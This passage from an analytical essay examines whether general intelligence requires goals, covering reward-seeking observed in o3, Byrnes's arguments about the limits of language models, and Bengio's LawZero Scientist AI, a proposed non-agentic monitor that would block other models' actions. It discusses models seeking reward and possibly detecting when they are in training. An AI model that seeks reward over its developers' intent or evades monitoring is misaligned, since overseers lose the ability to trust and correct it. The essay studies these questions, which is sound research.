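These results don't show that o3 needed to seek reward to become capable. Its reward-seeking and its abilities grew during the same training, but neither necessarily caused the other. Through hitchhiking, training can produce goals that the capability doesn't require.

Højmark and colleagues think reward-seeking will be hard to train away because a model that does what its developers intend can score just as well as one that seeks reward, provided that the grader rewards what the developers intend. This suggests that reward-seeking is optional. But the alternative they describe, a model guided by its developers' wishes, may also have a represented goal. The comparison shows that one goal can replace another, as Byrnes's Category C drives could replace hunger, but not that a model could have no goals.

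Base models are better evidence on that point because they solve hard problems without having been trained with rewards. A base model can write as a burglar or a police officer, depending on the text it is given, so it is hard to argue that either character's goals are the model's own.

Someone who thinks general intelligence needs goals could still argue from the variety of training tasks. A general system has to handle many kinds of task, so developers will train it on many kinds, and if van der Weij and colleagues are right, that makes reward-seeking more likely. Generality and goals would then tend to occur together. This is a good reason to expect goals in systems that developers build by rewarding outcomes, but like a constraint theorist's account of vertebrate brains, it doesn't cover systems built in other ways.

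The most useful experiment would be to remove reward-seeking from a capable model and test which abilities it loses. Unlike neurologists studying brain damage, AI researchers can save a copy of the system beforehand and repeat the experiment from the same starting point.

### Byrnes on what language models cannot do

Byrnes doubts that today's language models are good evidence on this question, because he doesn't think they are generally intelligent. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he says that many people are so impressed by what the models know that they overlook what they cannot do. His example is founding a company and growing it over several years until it earns $1 billion a year. People do this, but Byrnes says that language models working without human help fall "wildly, comically short". If people were like current AI systems, he suggests, we could manage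 small parts of running a business, but angels would have to keep giving us our next task.

Byrnes traces this to how the models learn. He thinks their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text, which is roughly what Yue and colleagues' experiments suggest about smaller models. Because they rely on imitation, he thinks, language models can't figure things out beyond what people have already worked out, at least in the way that human societies can. He argues that billions of language models could not invent language unless it was already in their training data, whereas billions of people invented language and science from nothing.

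The proofs from autumn 2026 count against a strong version of this argument. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before, so the model that helped prove it could not have copied the proof from a person. Byrnes could answer that Alpöge was working with Claude, and that both could draw on centuries of human mathematics. That seems a fair point about inventing a whole science, but human mathematicians also work with others and draw on earlier mathematics.

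Byrnes's claim about autonomy has held up better. Publishing an app for $1,000 is a complete project, and it involved dealing with the outside world as well as writing code. But it is a very small step towards a company with $1 billion in revenue, and a person supplied the idea. It is hard to judge the size of the remaining gap from ordinary benchmarks. According to MINT Research, Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can make AI look better or worse than it is in use because they favour tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically. MINT Research also notes that in some well-known tests of automated research, an agent only has to improve a fixed score, not choose which hypothesis to pursue.

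This matters for the question about goals because we would expect a system without goals to be bad at deciding what to do next. In this respect, language models resemble Habib's professor, who spoke only when spoken to. But a lack of wanting is only one possible explanation for their failures on long projects. Another is that they don't keep learning as they work, as Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would. Even an ambitious employee would struggle to build a company if they learned nothing lasting from the job.

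Whether the failures count against general intelligence also depends on the definition. Running a company for years without help also tests whether a system can keep setting itself problems, which the plainer definition doesn't require. Byrnes doesn't insist on a stricter definition, and says he neither knows nor cares exactly where the line between AGI and other systems lies.

Byrnes also argues that rewards are indispensable. He points out that MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns games by reinforcement learning, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. That is true because MuZero learns to act only from rewards. But a language model learns what to write next from text, and Yue and colleagues' base models clearly did not answer at random.

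Byrnes's deeper objection to building AGIs with no preferences about the future state of the world is that they would do nothing of note. A less cautious company would soon outcompete them, he argues, since "it's hard to get things done except by wanting things to get done". He thinks developers might try to build such an AGI and fail, but he doesn't call it impossible. A system could be generally intelligent and still lose to competitors, so even if his objection is correct, it gives companies a reason to build goals into their systems but leaves open whether intelligence requires them.

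### How far Scientist AI has got

Bengio is trying to build the kind of system that Byrnes expects to be useless. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its main project is Scientist AI.

As of November 2026, LawZero was still building the system. Its research page describes the system as an aim and presents papers about the design and its motivation, along with experiments on existing models. In one experiment, researchers disturbed language models' internal activity while the models processed one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could often tell, sometimes perfectly. This result may help researchers learn whether a model can detect that it is in training, but the experiment did not test whether a goal-free predictor can reason.

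In July 2026, NVIDIA donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating core components of its system at scale. The same month, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported on LawZero's formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that would monitor other companies' models, assess their proposed actions, and block those actions if necessary.

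Agents have published apps, and models trained with reinforcement learning have helped prove famous conjectures. Scientist AI has no comparable results, so it cannot yet serve as an example of general intelligence without goals. The lack of results is not much evidence that such intelligence is impossible, because the project is less than two years old and its budget is tiny compared with what the leading AI companies spend on agents.

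Scientist AI's first successes may not settle the matter either. A system could work well as a guardrail, estimating whether proposed actions are dangerous, and still be unable to prove a theorem or plan an experiment. A better test would be to give a finished Scientist AI the problems that agents now solve, with ordinary code to carry out its suggestions, and see how much of the difference remains.
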